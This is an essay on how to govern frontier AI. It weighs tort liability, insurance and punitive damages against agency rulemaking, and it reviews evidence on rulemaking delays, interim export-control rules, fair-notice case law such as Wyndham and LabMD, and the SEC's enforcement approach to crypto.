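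Weil was replying to *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), in which Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, argued the opposite. Frazier thinks it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because society has not yet worked out what to expect of AI and judges without technical expertise could steer the technology in ways they did not intend. He also argues that state officials may lack the staff to enforce AI laws, and that dozens of different state laws would hurt small developers most. He wants Congress to provide clear, uniform rules. At the time, the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, which the Senate later removed. Weil objected that the moratorium would have blocked state action without putting federal rules in its place.

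Frazier's worry about expertise applies more to negligence than to strict liability. Under strict liability, a jury does not have to decide whether the developer's tests were good enough, though it still has to decide what caused the harm. As Weil notes, strict liability also reduces the patchwork problem because it sets no list of precautions that could differ from state to state.

Weil's argument for liability is weakest for catastrophes. Under liability, society doesn't have to agree on the size of the risk, because each developer acts on its own estimate. But a developer that considers a catastrophe impossible will spend nothing to prevent one, and if it is wrong, it cannot pay for the damage. Weil's argument is strong for harms that are common, traceable and small enough for developers to pay for, because companies can learn from the first few court judgments.

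### Can punitive damages or insurance close the gap?

Shavell also showed that as the possible harm outgrows a company's assets, strict liability stops giving it enough reason to take precautions sooner than negligence does. Suppose the company with $20 billion can cut its chance of causing the catastrophe from 0.03% to 0.02% by taking the $5 million precaution. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay if the catastrophe happened, so the precaution saves it only $2 million on average. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution removes its entire expected loss of $6 million and is worth buying. But this works only if courts would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, and Weil doubts that they would look beyond established techniques.

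Punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation, can make up for the chance that a company escapes liability. If a company has a one in four chance of being held liable for a $1 billion harm, a court can multiply the damages by four, to $4 billion, which a company with $20 billion can pay. But punitive damages don't directly help when a company can't pay. A company with $20 billion already can't pay $100 billion for a catastrophe, so raising the bill to $300 billion makes no difference to it.

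Punitive damages could help indirectly if courts imposed them earlier, after smaller accidents that might have been much worse, an approach Weil has also argued for. Suppose the carelessness that could cause a $100 billion catastrophe is 100 times as likely to cause a minor accident first. A court could then add $1 billion, a hundredth of the catastrophe's cost, to the damages for each minor accident. A precaution that cut the chance of a minor accident by one percentage point would save the company $10 million on average, which is what the precaution is worth to society.

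This idea is clever, but it works only if minor accidents come first, the same precautions prevent both minor and major accidents, and a court can estimate the odds of something that has never happened. It also faces a legal obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a minor accident did $50 million of damage, an extra $1 billion in punitive damages would be twenty times the compensation.

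Compulsory insurance is more promising in theory. A law could require companies to buy full cover, which they have little reason to do voluntarily because much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that the effect of such a requirement depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a company is.

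If the company with $20 billion had to insure the other $80 billion, an insurer that could observe the precaution would cut the premium by $8 million. Together with the $2 million the company saves on its own account, that restores the full $10 million incentive. If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, the premium stays the same and the company still has no reason to take it. A policy that paid for all harms up to $80 billion would make matters worse, because the company would also lose much of its reason to prevent ordinary accidents.

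Insurers would therefore need to judge frontier models nearly as well as a regulator would, and be willing to sell the coverage. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers normally cap what they will pay, and may find AI catastrophes impossible to insure because nobody knows how likely or how large they are. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but it also regulates their safety.

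A government could instead bar companies that have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell found that a minimum asset requirement can help, but it also excludes small companies whose work would do more good than harm. In AI, it would tend to protect the largest developers from competition, and even they could not pay for the worst outcomes.

### The cost of acting on a mistaken theory

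All these calculations assume that the precaution works. Advance rules for a new technology rest on a theory of how it might cause harm, and the theory may be wrong. An ineffective test wastes money, delays useful products and takes safety staff away from real problems. Frazier warned in AI Frontiers about "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of improving safety.

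Suppose regulators are 60% confident that a precaution works. It costs each developer $5 million a year, and is worth $10 million a year if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Everyone will know after one year which is true, whether or not there is a rule. Over five years, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average net benefit per developer |
|---|---|
| Require it now, with no way to change the rule for five years | $5 million |
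| Wait a year, then require it only if it works | $12 million |
| Require it now, and repeal the rule after a year if it doesn't work | $13 million |

Acting early is either the best choice or the worst, depending on whether the government can correct its mistakes. This is a good argument for waiting when the possible harm is modest and rules are hard to change.

If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, a precaution that works is worth $100 million a year, and even the rule that nobody can change now does better than waiting. Its average benefit is $275 million, against $228 million for waiting, because a year without protection costs more than several years of a rule that may be useless. These figures understate the case for acting early if the harm is irreversible, because a society cannot learn from a permanent catastrophe and try again.

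This reasoning can justify almost any rule if the imagined disaster is large enough. With $1 trillion at stake, the precaution is worth its cost even if it has only a 5% chance of working. Regulators therefore need evidence that a danger is real, such as tests showing that a model helps non-experts with the difficult steps in making a weapon. Where the evidence is weak, they can start with requirements that cost little if the theory is wrong, such as reporting test results, before they consider banning a release.

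## How slow is rulemaking?

US agencies finish most rules within two years of proposing them. Highly contested rules can take much longer, and the usual figures leave out the time an agency spends preparing its proposal. Rulemaking is slow compared with recent progress in AI, but a lawsuit that a company fights to the end can easily take as long. An agency can put a rule into force within days when the law lets it skip the comment stage.

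### Why rulemaking might have slowed down

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), named the problem the "ossification" of rulemaking. In the classic account, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that notice and comment had come to require so many extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that it was no longer so clearly better than case-by-case decisions. Agencies were starting to look for ways around it.

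In *Justice Denied*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, McGarity (2013) blamed the courts for much of the delay. Under "hard look" review, which the Supreme Court endorsed in 1983, judges set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that conflict with its own evidence. Wealthy opponents can therefore hire consultants and lawyers to attack every detail of a proposal. The agency can't risk leaving a serious criticism unanswered, because a court can send the rule back for an incomplete explanation without finding the rule itself wrong. To guard against this, staff write explanations hundreds of pages long.

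Presidents and Congress added more work to rulemaking. The cost-benefit analysis for a major rule can cost over $1 million, and an agency must also study the effects on small businesses. White House reviewers can then press for changes or delay the rule, sometimes at the request of the companies it would regulate.

An agency that has completed this process once has little reason to reopen the rule. The law requires EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, but McGarity notes that it has rarely finished a review unless a lawsuit forced it to. This may be the most worrying part of the thesis for frontier AI, because a regulator would need to update any technical threshold repeatedly.

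### What happened when researchers counted

For twenty years the evidence for ossification came mostly from studies of single rules or single agencies. *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, by Yackee and Yackee, instead tracked every notice-and-comment rule that the US Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990, about 2,800 rules. It compared proposals made up to 1975 with later ones, because supporters of the thesis said ossification began in the middle or late 1970s. Interior suited the test because its main agencies regulated many subjects, from mining to endangered species, and existed throughout the period, unlike EPA, which was created in 1970.

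Interior issued over 50% more rules a year after 1975. It finalised nearly 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and nearly 88% in the later one. If the thesis were right, Interior should have issued fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more of its proposals and taken longer to finalise the rest.

Much of the rise in output came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which gained a large new job when Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The figures show that the added procedure did not stop an agency from acting when Congress wanted it to, but it is impossible to tell from them how many rules Interior would have issued with less procedure.

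Rules did take longer, however:

| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Time for 90% to become final | About one year | About two years |

Whether this is too slow depends partly on what the extra time produced. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, and much of the new text answered public comments. In 1959, the Service could respond to comments by stating only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". Delays of five years or more remained rare, affecting only seventeen of the department's rules, or less than 1%.

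The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* describes earlier work by the same two scholars that found a similar pattern across the federal government. Most of the 14,495 rules they studied took well under two years. White House review was associated with faster completion for most rules, and with added delay only for the few that were already stuck. This is surprising because ACUS had warned in the 1990s that such review could "unduly slow the entire system". The finding does not show that review itself saves time, since agencies may give more attention to rules they know the White House will read.

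*Ossification's Demise?* (Johnson 2008) found that rules issued between 2001 and 2005 by EPA, a more contentious regulator than Interior, generally took one and a half to two years. Rules subject to the most demanding procedures took little longer than the others. But opponents challenged 75% of the agency's most economically important rules in court, so disputes often continued after publication.

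### Are the important rules different?

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study tested the wrong claim. He accepted that most rules are uncontroversial and that agencies can issue them quickly. The ossification thesis, he argued, concerns the hundred or so rules each year with the largest economic effects, which are hard to see in a count of all the rules one department issues. McGarity later made the same concession, limiting the thesis to "high stakes" rules that companies will spend heavily to fight.

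This narrower claim is more plausible, and the Interior data give it some support. After 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. Both groups went through notice and comment, but the endangered species rules were often politically charged and scientifically complicated. The procedure seems to become slow mainly when people have a reason to fight over the rule or the evidence is hard to assess. A binding rule on frontier models would probably meet both conditions.

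Pierce also objects that the usual measurements of rulemaking time start too late, because they leave out the work of preparing a proposal that can survive in court. This work can take longer than everything that follows. In a study of ninety EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, which Pierce cites, the agency took an average of four years to prepare a proposal and another year and a half to issue the final rule. Pierce's inference that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years goes too far, because the EPA rules set technically demanding limits on toxic air pollution, while many of Interior's were routine. But leaving out preparation does understate how long rulemaking takes. The Commerce Department, for example, took more than ten months after President Biden's order just to propose its reporting rule for AI developers.

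It is hardest to measure how often agencies never propose a rule because they expect too much trouble. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this. Johnson raises the same problem, noting that EPA's average rulemaking time would fall if the agency avoided its most contentious subjects. The counts therefore show that agencies usually finish the rules they start, but not whether they start enough of them.

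### The FTC's extra procedure

The FTC comes closest to a natural experiment, because Congress has made it write some rules under a much heavier procedure than others. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which Congress extended in 1980, governs the FTC's general rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, sets out the main additions to ordinary notice and comment:

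1. The FTC publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and possible approaches, and sends it to two congressional committees.
2. It publishes the proposed text with a preliminary analysis of benefits and costs.
3. If anyone asks for one, an independent officer holds an oral hearing, where affected parties can cross-examine witnesses on important disputed facts.
4. FTC staff write a report, and the hearing officer then writes a recommended decision.
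5. The public gets at least 60 more days to comment on both documents.
6. With the final rule, the FTC explains how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy.

Lubbers then compared how long the FTC's rules took:

| FTC rules | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules begun before the Act, under ordinary procedure | 10 | About 3 years |
| New rules under Magnuson-Moss | 7 | 5.57 years |
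| Amendments under Magnuson-Moss | 9 | 5.26 years |
| Rules for which Congress allowed ordinary procedure, 1993–2009 | 12 | 287 days |

Ten of the last twelve rulemakings took less than a year, including one that drew 64,000 comments. But the FTC spent an average of more than eight years each on six Magnuson-Moss proceedings that never produced a rule.

The contrast between five years and 287 days exaggerates the effect of the procedure. Congress had already chosen the subjects of the twelve quick rules, and often told the FTC to regulate them, which left much less to argue about. Lubbers also measured Magnuson-Moss rules from the advance notice, where there was one, but measured the others only from the proposal. The ten older rules are a fairer comparison, because the FTC had picked their subjects itself. By that comparison, Magnuson-Moss added roughly two and a half years.

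Walters (2022), in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*, argues that even this blames the statute for too much. Walters attributes the collapse of FTC rulemaking to business lobbying, congressional pressure, and agency leaders in the 1980s who did not want to write rules. The FTC also caused some of the delay itself. For example, its internal regulations required the staff report and the extra comment period, and Walters notes that it has since removed several such obstacles.

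Evidence from the time partly supports Walters. ACUS's *Trade Regulation Rulemaking Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty-Federal Trade Commission Improvement Act* (1980) examined eight early proceedings. On average, more than 27 months passed between the end of the hearing and the commissioners' first meeting on the rule. The commissioners had rarely narrowed the issues beforehand, so the hearings produced enormous, badly organised records. Kenneth Culp Davis, an administrative law scholar who wrote separately, mostly blamed excessive cross-examination, which the statute gave the FTC ample power to limit. ACUS still concluded that Congress should not ordinarily impose such procedures.

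Recent rules suggest that the FTC can work faster under the Act than its old average. It published a final rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies in March 2024, a little over two years after the advance notice. A rule against fake reviews took less than two years. But each additional step gives opponents another possible ground for a lawsuit. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule on subscriptions because the agency had not issued the preliminary analysis in step 2.

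### Can a rule keep pace with AI?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, the best score on a revised version was 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The increase took fourteen months, less time than EPA typically needs to turn a proposal into a rule.

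If a regulator had proposed in July 2025 to require extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on this test, the rule would have seemed to cover only a few exceptional future systems. On EPA's usual schedule, it would become final between January and July 2027, when the best models would have been far above the threshold for months. At the FTC's median of 190 days for rules under ordinary procedure, it would have been final in early 2026, perhaps in time to be useful.

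A test score is only a rough guide to danger. Rules also become outdated at different rates. A duty to report serious incidents or to give inspectors access does not become obsolete when models improve. Slow rulemaking is most troublesome for rules that name particular tests, scores or amounts of computing power, because the regulator would have to repeat the rulemaking procedure to change them.

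### How an agency can move faster

The main way for an agency to speed up rulemaking is to issue an interim final rule and take comments afterwards. The agency usually justifies this by claiming "good cause", meaning that advance notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. It would have a strong claim if a test showed that a model already on sale could help novices make a biological weapon. Its claim would be much weaker if it said only that AI moves quickly, since the same is true of almost any new technology.

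The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment. Export controls have a broader exemption under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which applies whether or not an agency can show urgency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly used interim final rules to restrict sales of advanced chips.

On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around those restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. The rule took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send such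 chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned customers.

Four days is extremely fast for a rule with such wide commercial effects, but that count again starts late in the process. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* already described the rule as overdue. Skipping the comment stage did not shorten the debate inside the government, but it left companies little time to prepare, and Morrison Foerster notes that some of the changes were unexpected.

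Interim rules can last a long time. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a licence requirement for chips that BIS introduced in November 2023 was still fully in force in May 2026. McGarity considers it a serious weakness of interim rules that an agency can invite comments and never answer them, and suggests that Congress make these rules expire after three years unless the agency finalises them.

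Rules issued quickly can also fail quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which put worldwide licensing requirements on advanced chips and some model weights, took effect as an interim final rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. A full rulemaking would have been too slow for the outgoing administration. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gave May 15 as both the last day for comments and the general compliance date. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce some of the new requirements.

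These examples are of limited use for domestic AI safety. Export control covers rules about who may buy chips abroad, but probably not rules about how a company in California must test a model before selling it to Americans. For those, the regulator would need good cause or special permission from Congress.

### Cases can take just as long

Case-by-case enforcement is quickest when the company settles. Lubbers cites the legal scholar Daniel Crane's count of FTC cases over eighteen years. Of these, 1,524 ended in consent decrees without litigation, 475 involved litigation in federal court, and only 79 went through the agency's own hearings. An agency can also start a case quickly, as California did against OpenAI. But complaints and settlements usually don't produce a ruling on what the law requires.

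Getting that ruling can take many years. In 2013, the SEC began the case that led to the *Jarkesy* ruling on jury trials. It issued its final order in 2020 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2024. The FTC filed its monopoly case against Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 and lost at trial in November 2025. These are famous cases with determined defendants, so they are weak evidence of how long enforcement takes on average, just as a few notorious rules don't prove that all rulemaking is slow. But they are a reasonable guide to what might happen if a regulator tried to establish a new legal duty in a case against one of the richest AI companies.

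Once an agency's final rule takes effect, companies normally have to obey it during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it, but a company that the government has sued can usually continue the disputed conduct until it loses. If a case against an AI developer took as long as the one against Meta, the developer could release several generations of models before the court decided whether the first had been safe enough.

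An agency can shorten that wait by asking for a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stops a practice while the case continues. A judge can grant one within weeks, faster than any ordinary rulemaking. But the agency would need persuasive evidence about the particular model, and the order would normally leave other developers free to release similar models.

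## Can a company be punished under a standard nobody wrote down?

A company can be punished under an unwritten standard if it could reasonably have foreseen that its conduct might be illegal. US courts accept very broad standards for businesses, so an agency can often take action without first specifying what the company should have done. Courts are much less tolerant when the agency had previously accepted the conduct, or when it wants to fine a company for misreading an ambiguous rule. At least one appeals court expects an agency's orders to be far more precise than the statute behind them.

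### What a company must be able to know

The Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents the government from punishing anyone without fair notice of what the law requires. Justice Kennedy (2012), in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, gave two reasons for requiring notice. Companies need to know their obligations to comply with them, and officials need precise standards to avoid enforcing the law arbitrarily.

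The case concerned a ban on indecent broadcasts. Under the FCC's 2001 guidance, a brief or isolated reference was less likely to count as indecent. Fox then broadcast two awards shows in which celebrities swore, and ABC showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in a police drama. In 2004 the FCC decided, in a case about another broadcast, that even a single expletive could be indecent. It applied the new policy to the earlier Fox and ABC broadcasts and fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million.

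The Supreme Court set aside the FCC's orders. The government cited a 1960 statement that nudity on television might raise "a serious question", but the FCC had since excused a thirty-second scene as "very brief". The FCC had not fined Fox, but Fox won too because the FCC could use the violation to increase a later penalty and the finding could harm Fox's reputation. An AI regulator that declared a developer's past tests inadequate might therefore lose a fair notice challenge even if it waived the fine.

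An agency can also fail to give notice by writing an unclear rule. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had distilled solvent contaminated with PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, so that it could reuse the solvent, and had then burned the PCBs. EPA read its disposal rules to forbid distilling the solvent first and fined the company $25,000. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted EPA's reading but cancelled the fine, because the rules were unclear and EPA's offices had disagreed about them. Under the court's test, a company acting in good faith must be able to work out with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expects before it can be fined.

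Long official silence can also mislead companies. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), two drug company representatives claimed overtime pay. For decades the industry had treated such workers, who by then numbered about 90,000, as "outside salesmen" with no right to overtime, and the Labor Department had never brought a case about it. In 2009 the department announced in a brief in another private lawsuit that the industry was wrong. The Supreme Court refused to defer to this reading because doing so would have imposed "potentially massive liability" for conduct well before the announcement. A frontier AI developer would struggle to make the same argument, since no agency has had decades to object to how developers test their models.

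### New principles and old conduct

Under the second *Chenery* decision, an agency may announce a new principle while deciding a case and apply it to what a company has already done. Courts limit this with a separate test that applies to back pay and other orders as well as fines.

Judge McGowan (1972), in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. National Labor Relations Board*, set out the test in a dispute about a strike at a Coca-Cola bottling plant in Dallas. When the strike ended in 1966, an employer that had permanently replaced its strikers could treat them like any other job applicants. In 1968 the NLRB changed its policy in another case and required employers to offer them vacancies. It then ordered the Coca-Cola company to give strikers back pay for jobs that had come open before the change. The court refused to enforce this part of the order, after weighing five factors:

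1. whether this is the first case to apply the new principle
2. whether the principle breaks abruptly with settled practice or fills a gap in unsettled law
3. how much the company relied on the old rule
4. how heavy a burden the order imposes
5. how much the statute's purpose would suffer if the agency applied the principle only to later conduct.

Surprisingly, the first factor makes courts more willing to apply a new principle to the company in the first case than to other companies that also acted before the decision. One reason is that people would have less incentive to argue for a change in the law if they could not benefit from winning.

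Companies rarely have as strong a case as the Coca-Cola bottler. According to the appeals court in *Beneli v. NLRB*, the NLRB usually applies new policies to all pending cases, subject to a similar balance. In *Sanitary Truck Drivers and Helpers Local 350 v. National Labor Relations Board*, Judge Wilkins (2022) even rejected the Board's attempt to spare a recycling company from a new test. The Board had argued that the old law had been clear for thirty years, but its decisions had varied, and it had no evidence that the company had relied on them. An AI developer would face the same difficulty because it could seldom point to a clear earlier ruling that its testing was adequate, so a court would probably see a new principle as filling a gap.

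Courts worry more about financial penalties than about orders that govern future conduct. McGowan quoted another judge, Henry Friendly, who wrote that judicial "hackles bristle still more" when an agency imposes a financial penalty for conduct that a company might have avoided with earlier warning. If a regulator only orders a developer to use outside testers from now on, the developer pays nothing for its past mistake and has a chance to comply before it faces a penalty. This works only if the order makes clear what the developer must do.

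### Wyndham: when a broad standard is enough

The FTC began bringing data security cases in 2005 under its general power to stop "unfair" and "deceptive" practices. It had no general rule listing the precautions companies had to take. By 2015 it had pursued more than 50 companies, and only two had refused to settle, according to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies*.

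One of the two was the hotel group Wyndham. Judge Ambro (2015) recounted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* that hackers broke into the company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took card details from over 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. After the first attack, Wyndham failed to look for the malware the hackers had used, and they used it again.

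Wyndham argued that the FTC had never explained which security practices the law required, and that the company was entitled to "ascertainable certainty". The court disagreed, partly because Wyndham had insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. If none did, the judges were interpreting the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled to notice only of what the statute meant. The bar for notice is low for a civil law on business conduct, so it was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

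The court thought a company could apply the statute's cost-benefit test for unfairness to its own security, even if some cases would be close. Wyndham's case was not close, because the FTC accused it of leaving out basic protections altogether. After the second attack, the risk should have been "painfully clear".

Wyndham could also have learned from the FTC's publications. A 2007 guidebook recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption. In an earlier complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, the FTC made allegations that closely matched those against Wyndham. The judges agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were of little use in understanding the law's specific requirements, but the complaints at least showed what the commissioners thought was unfair. The judges also doubted whether companies in 2008 would have known to read them. The FTC's lawyer replied only that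 a "careful general counsel" would.

The court decided only that the case could continue, not that Wyndham had broken the law. Ambro thought companies needed more warning when courts deferred to an agency, because the agency could choose any reasonable reading of a statute and might change it under a new president. *Loper Bright* has since ended that deference on most ambiguous statutes, so companies have a better chance of defeating an agency's interpretation but a weaker claim to advance notice of it. If Congress expressly let an AI regulator decide what counts as adequate testing, the stricter notice requirement would probably apply again.

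### LabMD: when an order is too vague

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, violated company policy by installing the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer. For ten months this exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file, falsely told LabMD that others were sharing it, and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

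The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An FTC administrative law judge dismissed the case because the agency had not shown that anyone had suffered, or was likely to suffer, substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order would last at least twenty years.

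Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, threw out the FTC's order. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, then asked how a court would enforce it. Suppose the FTC complained that LabMD had failed to take precaution "x". One expert would testify that a reasonable security programme needed x, and an equally qualified expert would disagree. The order would give the judge no way to choose between them. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y, and then z, until the court was managing the company.

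Violating the order could cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day, or about $15 million a year, so the court thought the company had to know exactly what to do. The FTC might have won with a narrower case. Tjoflat suggested it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. The outcome was rather unexpected, since the two sides spent only six pages of their briefs on this point, according to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018).

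The *Wyndham* court accepted a reasonableness standard and the *LabMD* court rejected one because they were deciding different questions. In *Wyndham*, the question was whether a broad statute gave enough warning for a case to proceed, while in *LabMD* it was whether a company could follow a direct command backed by heavy penalties. An agency can therefore start with a broad standard, but by the end of the case it should be able to say what the company must change. This seems fair, because by then the agency has studied the company for years.

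*LabMD* still creates a practical problem for the FTC, which had deliberately relied on evolving industry standards in its security orders. Boshell notes in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the ruling put the enforceability of those orders in doubt. The decision binds courts in only three southeastern states, but a company that does business there can generally challenge an FTC order in the same appeals court.

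### Does uncertainty make companies more careful?

Vague standards can discourage useful activity. In the *Fox* litigation, a lower court found "ample evidence" that uncertainty about what counted as indecent had deterred broadcasters from airing lawful material, though the Supreme Court did not rule on this. An AI developer might withhold a useful medical model because it cannot tell whether its tests would satisfy a court.

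Unwritten standards may also favour companies with large legal departments. Wyndham could afford to fight, while LabMD is "usually described as being defunct due to the expense" of its defence, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Overturns FTC LabMD Order*. LabMD is only one example, and detailed rules can burden small firms too. Most frontier developers can afford good lawyers, so the disadvantage would fall mainly on new entrants and smaller companies that adapt existing models.

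The main argument for leaving a standard vague is that companies can follow a precise rule while defeating its purpose. If a rule listed the exact questions a model must refuse to answer about biological weapons, a developer could train it to refuse those questions and little else. A duty to test reasonably would cover this evasion. Congress similarly left "unfair" undefined because it thought a complete list of unfair practices was impossible.

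Uncertainty may also lead companies to take extra care. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that it can push them in either direction. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million penalty if a court finds its tests inadequate, and a clear rule would require it to spend $20 million on them. The table, which uses invented numbers, compares its average total cost under two vaguer standards:

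| Spending on tests | Chance of a penalty if the standard is slightly vague | Average total cost | Chance of a penalty if the standard is very vague | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 90% | $100 million | 60% | $70 million |
| $20 million | 40% | $60 million | 55% | $75 million |
| $30 million | 5% | $35 million | 50% | $80 million |

The developer spends $30 million under the slightly vague standard, because better tests greatly reduce its risk of punishment, but only $10 million under the very vague one, because it will probably be punished whatever it does. A regulator can therefore leave some room for judgment, but it has to explain its decisions well enough for companies to see that more care makes punishment less likely.

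### When "reasonable" testing changes within a year

Suppose a law requires developers to test reasonably for biological risks. In January, every leading developer does this by asking its model difficult questions. By December, they also run trials to see whether novices can complete laboratory tasks with the model's help. The regulator then sues a developer over a model released in January.

If the developer ran no tests, or ignored its own results showing a serious danger, it is in much the same position as Wyndham. If it ran the usual tests, a court should judge it by what developers knew in January. A fine would be especially hard to defend if the regulator had called those tests adequate in its guidance, as in *Fox*.

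But the developer may still be selling the model in December. Continuing to sell it without the newer tests is arguably new conduct, and by then the developer knows that accepted practice has changed. The regulator would have a stronger case against the continued sales than against the original release.

An order against the developer would be harder to write. After *LabMD*, the regulator should name the tests it wants, but the list might be out of date within a year. The regulator could ask to change the order later, though Tjoflat stressed that the company must then receive notice and a chance to respond. Naming tests and updating them this way is slower than demanding "state-of-the-art" tests, but the developer could tell whether it had complied.

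### Can a company's own safety policy supply the notice?

A company's published safety policy can supply notice if the regulator accuses the company of breaking its promises. Wyndham said in its privacy policy that it used "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls, and the FTC separately accused it of deception, alleging that it did not use them. An AI developer that promised to have outside experts test every model and then skipped the tests could hardly argue that it lacked notice.

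The policy is weaker evidence that the law requires every developer to run those tests. It suggests the developer knew about the danger and thought the precaution was practical, which would help prove carelessness. But a company may promise more than the law requires. If courts treated every promise as a legal minimum, developers would have a reason to publish weaker policies or promise only "commercially reasonable efforts", as Wyndham also did. Some frontier AI laws reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

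One developer's policy also gives its competitors little notice. But if all the leading developers published commitments to run similar tests, a company that skipped those tests could reasonably foresee that a court might find it careless.

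## What happened when the SEC governed crypto by lawsuit?

The SEC won many of its cases against crypto companies, but it never got a lasting answer to the main question of when a crypto token counts as a security. After a new president took office in January 2025, the agency dropped its largest cases within months, and it is now writing rules instead. Case-by-case enforcement had worked much better for the SEC in the past, when it used it to build most of US insider trading law.

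### How the SEC built insider trading law

In November 1959 the board of Curtiss-Wright, an aircraft manufacturer, cut the company's dividend. One director also worked for the brokerage Cady, Roberts & Co. and told a partner there before the news became public. The partner quickly sold Curtiss-Wright shares for his customers. No statute or rule specifically forbade this. The SEC had only Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in securities trading that it adopted in 1942.

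In its 1961 decision in *Cady, Roberts*, the SEC announced that people with special access to inside information must either disclose it or not trade. It suspended a Cady, Roberts partner from the New York Stock Exchange for 20 days, a suitably light punishment for breaking a new principle.

After that, it was mostly courts that refined the principle. A federal appeals court adopted it in 1968. In 1980 the Supreme Court narrowed it when it overturned the conviction of a printer who had bought shares in takeover targets after working out their names from documents he handled. The Court held that he owed no duty to the sellers. In 1997 it extended the law to a lawyer who had traded on the secrets of his firm's client. The SEC filled some of the gaps with rules, including one on takeovers later in 1980.

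The method worked partly because the SEC stated a principle that others could follow and the courts had decades to correct it. It also helped that a trader who was unsure about the law could easily comply by not trading, whereas an unsure crypto exchange could be certain of complying only by giving up much of its business.

### Why tokens were hard to classify

A company that sells securities to the public must normally register them with the SEC and publish information about itself. In the 1930s Congress defined securities with a list of more than 30 items, among them the vague term "investment contract". The Supreme Court gave that term its modern meaning in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company was selling strips of orange grove, mostly to people who lived elsewhere, and offering to tend the trees and sell the fruit for them. The Court held that these were investment contracts.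 The Howey test has four parts:

1. an investment of money
2. in a common enterprise
3. with an expectation of profit
4. from someone else's efforts.

Crypto tokens are units of value on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Ambro, 2025) explains that some tokens represent ownership of an asset, while others pay for a service or give the holder a vote on how a project develops.

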